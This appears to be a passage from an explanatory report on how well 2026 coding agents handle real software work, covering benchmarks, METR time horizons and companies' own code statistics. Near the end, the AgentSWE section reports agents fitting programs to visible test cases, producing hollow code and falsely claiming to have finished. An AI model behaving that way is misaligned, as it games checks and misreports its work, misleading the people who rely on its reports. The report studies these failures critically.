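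At least one model can do well at work that involves colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour days of general office work, with 15 colleagues, nine business systems and a company handbook. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than either of SWE-CoWork's leading models, solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The two benchmarks test different work, so their scores can't be compared directly, but this result makes it less likely that coordination alone explains SWE-CoWork's 8%.

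### Changing private company code

Most software work involves an existing system, often one that no model has seen in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on such systems, using code licensed from companies. One of the systems is an events app with more than 200,000 users.

In one task, a billing service issues invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent has to learn from the code how the service represents each case. It also has to ensure that the service still issues the invoice when an address is bad.

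Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest in September 2026, completing 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra followed with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol was last of the eight models, with 16.2%, even though it had fully solved 61.2% of the from-scratch tasks on E2E-SWE.

Each model attempted only ten tasks, eight times each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 27. The ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than the other, because a single task that one always solves and the other never does would move their scores apart by ten percentage points. Specific Labs also chose the tasks and published the results itself, and it benefits if public benchmarks look inadequate because it licenses private code for testing models.

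A larger comparison shows a similar result. SWE-bench Pro has a private set of 276 tasks from 18 startups, and every model scores lower on it than on the public set, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads on the private set with 51.5%, but scores 61.5% on the public one. The models may do better on the public set because they are familiar with its code, but the private tasks may also be harder.

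Larger companies also split their software across several repositories. If the to-do program's server renames a field, the phone app in another repository has to change too. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) collects 171 real changes of this kind and checks that none can be solved by editing only some of the repositories involved. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of five models, solved 58.48%. The most common kind of failure, at 44.2%, was inconsistency between repositories. Mismatches between files were similarly the most common failure in RepoGenesis's microservices.

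Agents also often complete only part of the work when connecting software to an outside service. In tests by the payments company Stripe, agents scored an average of 78.1% on real payment integrations but fully succeeded in only 29.4% of attempts (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*).

### Working code that is the wrong thing to build

A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, with a new interface and database structure and 267 passing tests. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across its code while working. The company would now have to maintain two systems for the same job.

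*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks from the data vendor Surge AI. Senior engineers wrote the tasks as short requests like "make this faster", and 38 of them are set in private production code. For each task, a grading agent reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and checks the attempt against a hidden list of criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria in the two most serious categories. More than half of those criteria concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the coding agent warned about a risk or reported its testing honestly.

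Another task asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which spreads traffic across a company's servers. An agent that makes the fix without mentioning this has done what the user asked but could still take the service down.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. No other developer's model passed more than 33.9%. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary requests, because every task was built around something that a frontier model had got wrong. Agents also can't get answers to questions during an attempt, so they can only ask for clarification in their final report.

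Whether an attempt passes also depends on who grades it. In a separate comparison, two engineers agreed on 85% of the criteria. Each task has about six serious criteria, and an attempt that misses any of them fails. If disagreements were independent and as common on those six as on the rest, a second engineer would reject about 62% of the attempts that the first one passed. The serious criteria may be clearer than the rest, which would reduce disagreement, but a score of 52% still depends on many judgements that competent people could dispute.

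*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can nevertheless take over from human reviewers. It bases this partly on the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. It also considers agents' skill at reviewing and the productivity of developers who use them. The benchmark scores are the weakest part of the argument, because an agent can pass the tests for a well-described bug without being able to tell whether a change should be made at all. For example, the duplicate donation system would have passed any review that relied on its 267 tests.

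METR reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench itself in a March 2026 note titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites this note. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, takes its tasks from freelance projects that clients paid for. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the original professional's, and the score is the share of projects where it is. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

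This is a stricter standard than passing tests, because the work has to be good enough for a client. But the results are only indirect evidence about software engineering, since the projects include video, architecture and graphic design as well as game development. Freelance projects also start with a written brief and end at delivery, so they leave out most of the negotiation and all of the maintenance.

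### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

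*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. The researchers estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for that long. Suppose its odds of success double whenever a task's length is halved. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The real curve may have a different slope, but a company that needs near-certain results always has to choose tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

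The estimates are also imprecise for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. MirrorCode's figure of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree is also an estimate rather than a measurement. METR's harder tasks from November should help separate the strongest models, but they make the newest horizons harder to compare with older ones.

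Models have improved more slowly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what a product should do is closer to this kind of work than to writing code for a finished specification.

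### What AI companies report about their own code

Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in October, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

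Google DeepMind's two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose agents and engineers make 100 changes to a to-do program. The agents write 95% of the lines, which is the AI's share of the code. Of the 100 changes, 90 pass every test, so the task success rate is 90%. A person has to step in on 88 of the 100, so 12% are made without human help.

None of these numbers determines the others. If an engineer made every decision and the agent typed every line, the AI's share would be 100% with no autonomy. If a company released everything its agents wrote, autonomy would be 100% even if half the changes were faulty. Benchmarks such as NL2Repo-Bench measure task success after a person has decided what to build, so they don't measure how often someone would have had to step in to reach that decision.

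The 88% figure may include changes where a person stepped in because company rules or habit required it, in which case the agents could have done more of the work alone. The figure also counts a one-word correction the same as a complete redesign.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of output. Agents in SlopCodeBench wrote more duplicated and wasteful lines than people do, so 45 times as much code does not necessarily contain 45 times as many features. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its code.

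METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how AI affected the pace of research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling is far smaller than a 45-fold increase in code.

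### Reasons to think the scores are too low

Some benchmarks give agents far fewer resources than a company would. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ProgramBench programs, but it rebuilt gotree almost perfectly on a far larger budget, which was still small compared with the cost of weeks of an engineer's time. Agents aren't short of resources on every benchmark, since Claude Opus 5.5 left hours of its allotted time unused on SWE-CoWork.

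Faulty tests also lower the scores. Heiner and colleagues cite two OpenAI audits of popular coding benchmarks, which found some tests that reject valid solutions and others that accept incomplete ones. The overly strict tests affect scores more when an attempt has to pass every test, because one of them is enough to fail a correct program, while a bad program that passes one lenient test will usually fail another.

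All-or-nothing grading also doesn't account for revision after the first attempt. A team would treat a nearly correct program as a draft, and for a company that already employs reviewers, how long they take to repair it matters more than whether it was perfect.

Published scores also go out of date quickly, so conclusions drawn from them about what agents cannot do can be wrong within months. On sudo L7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March, and by November the best public models had passed 24 hours on METR's new tasks.

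### Reasons to think the scores are too high

A lot of engineering work has already gone into the requirements documents, so the agent doesn't have to do it. An average NL2Repo-Bench document is about 70 times as long as SWE-CoWork's handoff note. Real requests are usually short. *RealSWE* (2026), a separate project from Real-SWE, found that people's actual messages to coding agents were shorter and more casual than benchmark tasks. Models did better when the request stated the desired behaviour and the reason for it.

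Agents also do better when they can check their work against known answers. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement, and none came close to meeting it. Some fitted their programs to the example cases they could see. Others wrote code that looked complete but did little when it ran, or claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

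The models' training data may also cover many of the benchmark programs and the products that models are asked to clone. Models score lower on private code, which is consistent with this, but no experiment has tested a model on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task.

The requirements and designs in benchmarks such as NL2Repo-Bench and RealBench come from finished code. For new software, someone has to decide on the requirements and design before any code exists, and a repository score doesn't measure the time this takes or the mistakes people make in doing it.
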